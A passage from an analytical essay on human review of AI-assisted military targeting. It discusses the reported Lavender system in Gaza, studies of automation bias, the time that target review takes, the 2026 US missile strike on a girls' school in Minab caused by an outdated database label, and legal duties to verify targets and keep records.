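| Fitters are working on army vehicles, but two nearby shops could take over the same day | Reject the workshop | Its loss would hardly delay repairs. The vehicles themselves may be targets, with their own file |
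| Fitters are working only on tractors | Reject, and correct the database entry and the map label | No current military use |
| Cloud hid the site | Defer again, and reject if nothing arrives before the crossing | No new evidence |

Staff are most likely to get the second row wrong. The footage would confirm what the software found, and people who have waited two days for confirmation may treat it as settling the matter. An officer who has written the row in advance is less likely to forget the other two shops.

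A rejected target can be nominated again. If the two other shops burn down or the army takes them over, the staff can reopen the file, starting from that fact.

### The Lavender list

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) is the best-known account of an army that reportedly stopped checking each person it targeted. It reports the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that in earlier wars the army bombed people at home only if they were senior commanders, and an officer first had to confirm the man's rank, his address and his presence in the house. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, they said, the army extended this category to every member of Hamas's military wing, including junior fighters whom nobody had tracked before.

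That produced far more names than officers could research one by one. Lavender reportedly learned the characteristics of known fighters, looked for them in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then approved the list for general use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer, called B. in the report, said he handled dozens of targets a day and spent about 20 seconds on each, checking only that the target was a man.

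In Wolf's terms this is an additional human feature, since the officer applied a test of his own. But the test could catch only women whom the software had marked by mistake, and every wrongly listed man would pass it. According to B., the most common error arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Other reported errors involved police officers, civil defence workers, and residents who shared a fighter's name and nickname.

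The sample was a better check than the 20-second review. If it contained 400 names and 40 were wrong, the true error rate at that moment probably lay between 7 and 13 per cent. On a list of 37,000, a rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people who did not belong to the group. The army therefore had a usable estimate of its error rate, but no way to find which names were wrong.

The estimate also became outdated, because changes to the threshold and to the definition of a Hamas operative produced lists different from the one the staff had sampled. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings, under constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets. At times the definition also widened to include police and civil defence staff. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that the training data already included employees of Gaza's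 internal security ministry. A yearbook article from IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, makes the general point that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate even if the software works well.

Some of the officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source thought verifying junior fighters was a waste of staff time, and accepted that some attacks would be mistakes. B.'s argument is serious, because grief and anger do distort judgement. It supports using the software to make the first selection, but not skipping the check that follows.

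Lack of time was a weaker excuse for 20-second checks than it seems. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while half an hour each would take 18,500 hours. Two hundred analysts working 12-hour days could do that in about eight days, which would be hard but possible for an army at war. Half an hour may be too short for some names, and the analysts would have had other work.

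All of this depends on unnamed witnesses. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims, and Wolf uses the report as an illustration without implying that the army used the systems in this way. Longreads (2024) and the Israeli news site Ynet add little confirmation because they summarize existing reporting. The agreement of six insiders on specific details is still significant evidence, particularly where they describe their own work.

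### The Israeli review procedure

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. In a June 2024 statement, since updated, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. In a separate reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

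Under the official procedure, an analyst has to examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules also require an assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike. Israeli legal writing defending the procedure also describes a "target room", where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets. On this account, the software is used only in the early intelligence work, and lawyers later check the factual claims as well as the legality of the attack.

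The two accounts disagree about what Lavender is. The army describes a database that only stores and connects reports, while Abraham's sources describe a system that rated the whole population. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the accounts partly compatible and says the important question is whether analysts vet the output. The army mostly describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did during the first weeks. An army can have a strict procedure and still let its staff shorten it under pressure, so a statement about the procedure doesn't show that staff followed it.

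The army has not published figures that could show how it applied its rules, such as how long analysts spent on each name, how many suggestions they rejected, or how many cases went through the target room in October and November 2023. If lawyers reviewed 37,000 names, there should be some record of that work. Until such records or an independent inquiry become available, the official account is good evidence of the rules but weak evidence of how the army applied them.

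The army's public summary has another gap that matters more for buildings. According to the summary, the standing procedure defines military objectives as objects that make an effective contribution to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use. This leaves out the second half of the legal definition, which requires a definite military advantage. The summary mentions military advantage only at the later stage, when the commander assesses a strike and weighs the expected harm. The full procedure may include the missing requirement. If it does not, an analyst could classify a disused workshop as a military objective, and if nobody lived nearby, a strike on it might then pass the proportionality assessment almost automatically.

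Commanders may also have been unable to tell which information came from AI. According to Ynet, a former senior military official said intelligence reports often did not show whether their contents came from human sources or from AI. Another doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew. A commander who cannot make that distinction cannot give the AI's information extra scrutiny.

### What a case about people shows about buildings

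The Lavender figures don't measure how often software recommends the wrong building. Shortcuts in review are also more dangerous for buildings, because the law requires each object to offer a definite military advantage but sets no such condition for a fighter.

Analysts might check a sample of 300 workshops and find that 90 per cent were repairing army vehicles at the time, but they still would not know whether destroying the next workshop on the list would achieve anything. That depends on the enemy's other workshops and the attacker's plans, which the sample does not cover.

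Some lessons still apply to other kinds of target because they concern the review. A random sample can estimate how accurate a list is overall, but it cannot verify any single entry. A check is useful only if it can detect the kinds of errors the software makes. Whoever lowers the threshold should order a new sample before anyone relies on the list again.

Gospel, the Israeli system for buildings, needs such checks at least as much. According to the IDF, it suggests that analysts concentrate on physical objects with a greater potential of "military affiliation" with a terror group. Affiliation could mean that fighters store rockets in a building, which may satisfy the legal definition after further checks. It could also mean that a member's cousin owns the building, which is only a fact about the owner. An analyst who confirms only the affiliation has verified the software's output but still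 has to apply most of the legal test.

### Automation bias

Even an officer who wants to check properly may be inclined to accept the system's recommendation. Some of the clearest experiments on this tendency, called automation bias, come from aviation. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator whose automated systems sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the failures that the automation did not announce. When a false message reported an engine fire, every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one supporting sign that had never appeared.

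Interviews used to reconstruct a targeting decision can contain the same kind of false memory. An officer may sincerely recall seeing army trucks in the yard when he saw only the label, so the record of what the screen displayed is better evidence than his recollection.

In a 1999 study, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students with it responded correctly to 59 per cent. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

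In a more recent experiment that is closer to targeting, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed people brief aerial images and asked them to decide whether each indicated enemies or civilians, and whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people reversed their decision, and accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, the level of chance. The researchers had told participants that the robot could be wrong.

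None of these participants was a targeting officer. The students had no professional training and the simulated missiles killed nobody, so officers might be more careful. Officers might also be more tired, and they work under orders. The pilots are the best comparison, and their experience did not protect them from bias. People can also be biased against AI. In a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little experience were the most inclined to trust it too much. The tendency levelled off as knowledge increased. A short introductory course could therefore leave officers at the stage where they are most likely to trust AI too much.

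Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This supports having officers sign for each proposition separately, because signing under "no other workshop within reach" without checking is harder than clicking "approve" once.

A force can measure how often its own reviewers miss false targets. In an exercise, trainers could put 20 false targets among 200 nominations and count how many the reviewers reject. If they catch six, the detection rate is 30 per cent, and the commander knows how little their approval adds. The trainers should include the false cases that are hardest to spot, such as a genuine army workshop that the enemy could replace the same afternoon, because reviewers who reject every civilian tractor shop may still approve all of those.

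### The hours that review takes

An armed force can calculate in advance how long checking will take. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 targets take 500 working hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 42 people. At 20 seconds each, they take less than six hours. A targeting cell of 20 people working 12-hour shifts has 240 working hours a day, enough for 480 half-hour reviews if nobody does anything else.

Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than on others. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are tanks, launchers and similar equipment, and 200 are dual-use buildings, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each piece of equipment, or about 133 hours in total. That leaves about 367 of the 500 hours for the buildings, or about 110 minutes each, which is enough for a proper search for alternative workshops. This works only if somebody can sort the targets reliably, and a repair shop that an old database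 labels "military" might be put in the ten-minute group.

Armed forces that use AI argue that it makes checking a recommendation easier. The IDF says the technology lets its staff concentrate on assessment, verification and decisions. In a statement to The Washington Post, reprinted by the NZ Herald, it said the tools had if anything minimised collateral damage and made the process more accurate. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, on staff who used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Automating that work can save time without weakening verification, because copying detections between systems does not help verify a target.

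How the saved time is used depends on how many targets the commander wants. Suppose that preparing a target by hand takes four hours and checking it takes one. A cell with 240 staff hours a day can handle 48 targets. If software cuts preparation to half an hour and the cell still handles 48 targets, it has four and a half hours to check each one. If the commander orders 400 targets with the same software, preparation takes 200 hours and leaves six minutes for each check.

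The available evidence suggests that armed forces have often favoured a larger number of targets. Abraham's sources describe commanders who shouted for more targets, and IEMed concludes that the Israeli army used AI to expand and speed up its targeting instead of refining it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also concludes that speed mattered more than accuracy. These assessments rely heavily on the same press reports, so they are not independent confirmation. Dorsey and Bo list speed, cognitive bias and system error among the pressures that distort human oversight.

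American law does little to prevent this. Lyngaas reports that it makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", which would be true whether a review took 30 minutes or three seconds. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

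A commander who believes the defence can act on it by limiting the number of targets to what reviewers have time to check. With 240 hours of review time a day and half an hour for each target, the limit is 480 targets a day, or about 436 if record-keeping adds three minutes to each. If he wants more, he can bring in more reviewers or show that some targets need less time. Someone can then compare the logged review times with the time he promised.

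## The Minab school strike and the records behind it

American planners do not seem to have worked under such a limit before the war with Iran. Officials told Bloomberg, in an account summarised by The New Indian Express, that the planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The target file is still secret. The physical evidence about the building and the missiles is strong, but the account of what went wrong on the American side comes mostly from unnamed officials.

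### The building and the strike

The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), one of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base. Just Security, drawing on New York Times reporting and satellite images, reports that the building was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. Workers fenced it off, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink.

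Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when 170 to 264 pupils were there. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved the children to a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security counts three missiles. Survivors told a UN fact-finding mission that the school was struck twice, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both counts may be right, because Just Security thinks the third missile probably landed nearby.

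The evidence that the missiles were American is very good. No other party to the war is known to use Tomahawks, and munitions experts found fragments at the site consistent with one. The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested in March that Iran might be responsible because "other nations have Tomahawks". Iran, however, has none. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that on 19 May Admiral Cooper of Central Command conceded that the Pentagon's own inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

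The UN mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. This matters for the records because it points to a fault in the choice of target rather than in the weapon or its guidance. The wrong label would have distorted two legal assessments. It made the school look like a military objective, and it left the pupils out of the estimate of civilian harm, because planners would have expected few civilians in a military building.

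### The number of dead

Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, said 156 people died. Shalev lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds up to 155. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, 15 of whom were six years old. The UN mission attributes at least 178 deaths to the school strike and a second strike that day in the town of Lamerd. It counts 22 dead in Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab.

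Iranian state media and officials have given higher totals. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes a state media figure of 168 people, and Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gives 175, including 26 teachers. The Bulgarian site Fakti's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* gives 168 as the number of schoolgirls killed. If 26 teachers also died, those two groups alone would make 194, which is more than the reported total of 175. Someone seems to have mistaken the total of 168 for the number of schoolgirls.

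The best-supported estimate is that the strike killed about 156 people, some 120 of them children. The UN mission's chair, Sara Hossain, explained in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that the mission could not enter Iran to check this figure.

### How the old label stayed in use

According to the unnamed officials, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the main American target database, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that entry to set coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images.

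An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The Decoder attributes these details to the Los Angeles Times, and The New Indian Express attributes similar ones to Bloomberg. Both probably come from one account, because the DIA's comment in The Decoder's version was a reply to Bloomberg.

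The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least two years after the school was separated from the base, and should already have shown the fence and the new entrances. The imagery's age therefore cannot fully explain the strike. Either nobody looked closely at the imagery, or the people who did already believed the label.

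Former officials told Albergotti that the changes were subtle. They may have looked subtle from above, since a base can also have internal walls and a sports pitch. A new fence and a pitch are still a reason to look further, though they do not prove that a building is a school. An internet search would then have shown that it was one, because the school had been online for years and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

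After leaving the database, the target reportedly passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If all five groups relied on the same database entry, their reviews rested on a single source. It is unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this optional step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. As with the workshop, the agencies' agreement would have added nothing unless one of them had newer evidence.

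Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's sources, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. If 1,000 targets had needed review over three 12-hour days, ten people could have spent about 22 minutes on each target, while one person could have spent about two.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already reported long-standing deficiencies in the database in a 2020 report. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it.

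These warnings affect what was feasible under Article 57. The base was a fixed site that had probably been on an American list for years, and a force that knows its entries are old can check them before a war starts. This weakens a possible defense of the planners, that the collapse of diplomatic talks shortly before the war left them only days for checking.

### The dispute over Maven

In one of the first detailed accounts, from March 2026, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists, not with the software. They thought software that can compare large numbers of images would more likely have noticed the change than missed it. They said human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike and could have sent any anomaly for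 comparison by computer vision, but nobody could tell Albergotti whether they had. An early analysis by heise online, *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, also found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the target.

People involved in the Pentagon investigation later told Bloomberg that Central Command had relied too heavily on analysis systems such as Maven. Some military personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag inconsistent or outdated intelligence about a target. This claim is more specific and more plausible than "AI bombed a school". None of these accounts describes software that mistook a playground for a barracks or chose the school on its own.

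Palantir rejects the criticism, saying that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS News in October that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong," according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. He named human error as the likely cause but advised people to wait for the final investigation. Sankar has a commercial interest in that answer, but Bloomberg's sources may have interests too, since blaming a program can protect the officers who used it.

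Neither Bloomberg's sources nor Palantir disputes that the bad label came from a database that people maintained. They disagree about whether officers left the checking to Maven. If some officers thought Maven looked for stale data while Palantir thought this was the military's job, possibly nobody was checking for it.

Because Article 57 gives that job to the people who plan or decide on an attack, Palantir's denial, if it is accurate, strengthens the case against the command. Statements that humans made the decisions do not weaken that case, because they may well be true of a person who was reading a wrong label. Cooper said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, and David Petraeus, who once held Cooper's post, believed that a person had made the final call at Minab.

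Several facts that would settle the dispute remain unknown. No official has disclosed whether Maven proposed the school as a target, raised its priority or only displayed an entry already on a list. It is also unknown whether the reviewers saw the date of the intelligence, how long they spent on the target, or whether anyone reassessed it between the first and second missiles.

Palantir has since built more AI tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that could disqualify it. This does not prove that the earlier version was at fault. A tool that searches current maps and websites could have found the school, but one limited to the military's databases could have done so only if it reached the analyst's 2019 note. Palantir does not appear to have published any tests of these tools.

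### The target file, entry by entry

Nobody outside the American government knows what the file contained, or whether the school had its own file or shared one with the base. But the facts about the building allow an estimate of what each entry would have shown if an analyst had filled it in from current evidence.

| Entry | What current evidence would have put there | Would it have exposed the error? |
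|---|---|---|
| Description | A fenced plot with its own entrances and a painted sports field | Probably, since it does not match a building inside a base |
| Functional characterisation | No military work that anyone could name | Yes, if it covered this building and not the base as a whole |
| Significance | The base's value to the IRGC's navy | No, because that value may have been real |
| Expectation statement | What the navy could no longer do without this building | Perhaps, because the analyst would have had nothing specific to write |
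| Sources | One old classification, with its date, and pictures | Yes, if a reader noticed that nothing recent supported the classification |
| Confidence level | "High", if it matched the reviewers' reported confidence | No, and it would have discouraged further checks |
| Date of last information | A date years before the strike | Yes, at a glance |
| Intelligence gaps | Present use of the building not confirmed | Yes, but the entry is optional for vetting |

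A shared file would have made the error harder to see, because almost every statement in it could have been correct for the base and wrong for the school. For example, "supports naval operations" is a fair description of the compound but not of anything that happened in the classrooms. The expectation statement has the same weakness, because destroying the whole base could offer a definite military advantage while destroying the school offered none. An analyst who had to write one sentence on what the enemy would lose if only this building were destroyed might have checked who used it.

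The date is the clearest warning, because even a legal adviser who knows nothing about imagery can see that a building last observed years ago needs another look. But the date in the American entry shows when the remark was last saved, not how old the intelligence is, so saving the remark again while preparing for the war would have removed the warning.

With observation dates in the files, software could have quickly sorted all 1,000 targets by the age of their evidence. Suppose that 100 of them rested on evidence more than five years old. Half an hour is enough to open a recent image of a target and search for its address online, so checking all 100 would have taken 50 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about four people. Sankar claims that one person can now do in four hours work that once took 50 people two weeks. If he is even roughly right, the staff had time for these checks.

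A practical objection is that old dates are normal in a database full of old entries, so busy reviewers would learn to ignore them. Central Command would have needed a rule that takes a dual-use or formerly military building off the strike list until someone has rechecked it. The currency requirement in the 2016 American instruction is such a rule, but neither the cut-off in force in February 2026 nor any waiver of it is public.

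No entry would have revealed the analyst's 2019 note, because a list of sources contains only the reports somebody found and would not show that another exists in a separate system. The remark on intelligence gaps comes closest, since "present use not confirmed" would have given someone a reason to search the other systems.

### The AI record, field by field

The fields proposed earlier for recording an AI system's role would have done less to prevent the strike than the target file would have, but they would help a great deal in explaining it now.

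The list of inputs is the exception. If Maven's record had shown that all its information about the building's function came from one DIA label, and had given the date of the last observation, a reviewer would have seen how little evidence supported the target. Without that list, a reviewer could have mistaken copies of the label for separate sources, as happened with the workshop.

If the coordinates came from the database, probably no image detector had examined the building, and the field for the detector's label and score should have read "none". Reviewers who expected Maven to catch outdated information would then have known that no detector had checked the building, which might have helped. If one had, its score would have been hard to interpret, because a school and an office block on a base can look much alike from above.

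A saved prompt would matter only if somebody had asked a language model about the site, and no report establishes that anyone did. Asking for signs of civilian use might have turned up the school if the model could search the open internet, but asking for a summary of the site's military value would probably have produced only a rewording of the old label.

Neither the target's rank nor the model version would have revealed a problem, since a naval base belongs high on a list of military targets. The log of human changes could have shown that nobody altered the entry, which is a sign that nobody tested it, but reviewers also leave correct entries alone. Separate signatures might have helped more, because an officer who had to sign that the building was in military use on that date would have had to ask how anyone knew.

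The field that records what the system did would not have prevented the strike either, but it would show whether Maven nominated the building or only displayed it, which is the main point in dispute between Palantir and Bloomberg's sources. Investigators can check this if Central Command kept such a log. Otherwise, they have to rely on the memories of officers who now have strong reasons to remember events in a particular way.

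### Where the investigations stand

By 23 October 2026 the Pentagon had published no findings. According to Bloomberg, officials in Washington concluded within hours that the United States was responsible. A first military inquiry also found this likely, and in March the Pentagon opened a further investigation and interviewed service members involved in the strike. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported on 19 June that this investigation was in its final stages. In July CNN reported that a related intelligence review had been delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Trump cited an investigation in June when he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, but the public has not been able to read the evidence for that conclusion.

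The UN mission, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, has published its report, dated 14 September 2026. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a reprint of a UN news story, links to the full text. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found no evidence of military use of the school. It considered the failure to update the databases and confirm the target worse than negligence. In its view, the United States acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to Reuters in CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

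The mission has better evidence about the building than about the people who approved the strike. Witnesses and images can show that a school was recognisable, but not what a commander saw on his screen. For its full report, which also covers Iran's repression of protesters, the mission interviewed 73 witnesses, examined satellite images and video, and studied 75 Iranian government documents. It wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev. Its finding that the missiles were American rests partly on press reports about the Pentagon's first inquiry.

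Just Security reached a more cautious conclusion before the mission reported. It found the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, which a failure to take all reasonable measures would violate even if the error was sincere. But it doubted that anyone had committed a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. The crime it examined is intentionally directing an attack against civilian objects, and nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. It thought dereliction of duty under American military law was a more realistic charge, because negligence can be enough.

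The two assessments differ partly because they concern different crimes. The mission relied on recklessness, which requires awareness of a risk, not knowledge that the building was a school. Even a strike on a carefully chosen building can be indiscriminate, because Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I includes attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. It is harder to establish who was aware of the risk. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew that the site had changed, but that does not show that the commander knew it in 2026. Officials' general knowledge that the database was out of date better supports the mission's finding, although it is weaker evidence than a warning about one building.

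The State Department gives the report's findings no credibility, and a White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Neither addressed the report's evidence. The mission cannot prosecute anyone, but national courts and the International Criminal Court may use its work. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 22 November, relayed an Iranian report that Tehran had begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries, with some lawsuits already filed and others still being registered.

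If any of these cases reaches the question of recklessness, the date on the building's entry may be the best evidence of what the people who approved the strike knew. An old date in plain view would be evidence that they knew they were relying on old information. If the entry showed a recent date because somebody had saved the remark again, that would support their claim that they were misled.

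## Assessment, investigation and disclosure after a strike

The missiles at Minab hit a building that should not have been on a target list. When an attack hits the intended building, staff can compare the result with the military advantage predicted in the target file. The comparison helps them assess the next similar target, and a court, an investigator or a parliament may later want to see it.

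### Comparing the result with the expectation

American assessors estimate the physical damage to a target, then the functional damage (how much of its work it can no longer do), and finally the effect on the wider enemy system. The 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction sets standards for battle-damage graphics and provides for changes to the study of a target system after an assessment.

Heavy damage to a target may have little effect on the wider war effort. In August and October 1943, American bombers badly damaged the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in Germany. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks on this industry had "any measurable effect on essential war production". German firms had stocks of bearings, moved machinery to other sites and redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings.

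Suppose that new footage confirmed the workshop was repairing about 12 army vehicles a week, that the staff found no other repair shop within reach, and that the commander ordered the strike eight days before the river crossing. The prediction in the expectation statement is then up to 14 fewer repaired vehicles. After the strike, the fitters need three days to clear the yard and borrow a mobile crane, and then work outdoors at half the old rate.

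| Level | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Roof and lifts destroyed | Roof and lifts destroyed |
| Functional damage | 14 vehicles left unrepaired | About 9 left unrepaired |
| Effect on the brigade | 14 vehicles short at the crossing | Ten replacements arrived from another brigade |
| Benefit to the attacker | Fewer counter-attacks on the first troops across | Unknown, because the commander postponed the crossing |

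Three days without repairs left the brigade about five vehicles short, and five days of repairs at half speed left it short about four more. A report that covered only the physical damage would describe the strike as a complete success.

The ten replacements are harder to interpret. If they would have come anyway, the strike still left the brigade nine vehicles weaker than it would have been, even though a vehicle count would show no shortage. If the enemy sent them because of the strike, the brigade had no net loss, but another brigade is ten vehicles short, perhaps on a front where the shortage doesn't help the attacker. Assessors therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the attack, which photographs cannot show. Somebody other than the author of the expectation statement should make that estimate, because the author has a reason to find that the forecast came true.

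### One failed expectation and a long run of them

The legality of an attack depends on what the attacker expected, given the information reasonably available at the time. The best-known precedent concerns General Lothar Rendulic, who ordered his troops to devastate the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The pursuit never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that, in hindsight, the destruction had not been militarily necessary. It still acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have concluded otherwise from the conditions as they appeared to him.

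Reasoning backwards from results can go wrong in other ways too. In the Gotovina case, the trial chamber treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military objective as evidence of unlawful shelling. In 2012 the appeals chamber held that no evidence supported the 200-metre limit and acquitted General Gotovina by three votes to two.

A wrong forecast is also different from a mistake about what the building is. According to Just Security, the law imposes an objective duty, so a strike on a civilian object violates the rule of distinction even if the attacker sincerely believed it was a military target, whereas the United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. That dispute matters for Minab but much less for the workshop, where the fitters were repairing army vehicles and only the estimate of 14 was too high. A successful strike also does not excuse a careless decision.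 If nobody had checked the workshop and the bomb happened to expose a hidden rocket store, the officer who approved the strike would still have failed to verify the target.

A long run of failed forecasts is better evidence of a fault than a single failure. Suppose a unit attacks 40 dual-use buildings in a year, and each file gives a 70 per cent chance that the enemy will feel the loss. About 28 of the forecasts should come true. If assessors find that only 12 did, bad luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of so few would be less than one in a million if the forecasts were independent and the 70 per cent were right. The forecasts may not be independent, though, since the enemy may have introduced mobile repair teams in the spring, which would have spoiled dozens of them at once. Either way, the 70 per cent was wrong, and the unit has to find out whether the fault lies in its analysts,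 in a stock phrase that everybody copied or in the software that drafted the estimates.

The main legal effect of such a run is on the next attack. Once a commander has the figures, they are part of the information available to him, and he would struggle to show that it was reasonable to rely on another figure of 70 per cent from the same source. The run doesn't show which of the 40 attacks lacked a definite advantage, much less that 28 were unlawful.

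Real assessments have gaps, which can hide this kind of pattern. If the staff could judge only 22 of the 40 results, 12 as successes and 10 as failures, the true number of successes could be anywhere from 12 to 30, so the original estimate might still be right. The commander would learn more from following up a random sample thoroughly than from a quick look at whichever sites a drone happened to film.

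### Whether the reasons must be in writing

These comparisons are possible only if somebody recorded the expected military advantage before the attack. Article 52 does not require such a record, and lawyers who think there is a duty to make one base that duty on other rules.

One argument for recording the reasons for an attack starts from the precautions in Article 57, which require "constant care" to spare civilians as well as verification and, if necessary, cancellation. An officer who comes on duty at midnight can hardly tell that the case for attacking the workshop no longer holds if nobody recorded it. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies 2025) cites scholars who derive system-wide duties from the law, including Asaf Lubin, who argues that intelligence agencies must supply sound and comprehensive information. The argument for records is convincing for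 a headquarters that plans attacks over days with hundreds of staff, but weak for a sergeant under fire, who can verify a target by looking at it.

Another argument is that commanders cannot meet their obligations under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to prevent, suppress and report violations if they have no means of learning about them. But liability under Article 86 depends partly on the information a commander had, so some commanders might prefer not to be informed. The Rome Statute reduces that incentive by also making military commanders liable for their forces' crimes if they "should have known" about them.

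The duty to investigate is the strongest argument for recording the military advantage an officer expected from a strike, because an investigator can hardly establish that expectation without a record. Rule 158 of the ICRC's study of customary law requires states to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their forces. According to Just Security, American instructions require reporting and investigation whenever there is a credible allegation. However, Rule 158 concerns war crimes, and a commander who overestimated the military value of a repair shop has usually not committed one.

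In September 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research institute, published guidelines on investigating violations of the law of armed conflict. The guidelines recommend that forces record their operations and preserve evidence. They call for criminal investigation of suspected war crimes and allow administrative investigation of other violations. They also recommend that investigations be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt, and as transparent as security allows. The blog post *Investigating LOAC violations* (2019) describes the guidelines as non-binding and the product of five years' work.

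Sceptics reply that all this is good policy but not law, because states write explicit duties to record when they want them. The treaty protocols on mines oblige parties to record where they lay minefields, and a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war requires them, as far as practicable, to record and keep information on the explosive ordnance they use. None of these protocols requires parties to record why they chose a target. *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, a Just Security post announcing the guidelines, acknowledges that states have no detailed and agreed international standard to follow. The chapter *Investigating Violations of International Law in Armed Conflict* surveys state practice because the law on the subject lacks detail.

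The sceptics are right that a missing document does not by itself make an attack unlawful. Their case is weaker if they mean that a modern staff may choose to keep no records. Such a staff works through files, maps and messages, so verifying a target leaves a record unless somebody deletes it, and deleting it would obstruct an investigation that the law requires. AI systems can save their own logs, so it is hard to argue that keeping them was not feasible.

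### Who must prove what

A thin target file has different consequences depending on who asks for it.

| Forum | Who must prove the case | Standard | Likely effect of a missing file |
|---|---|---|---|
| International criminal court | The prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | Helps the accused |
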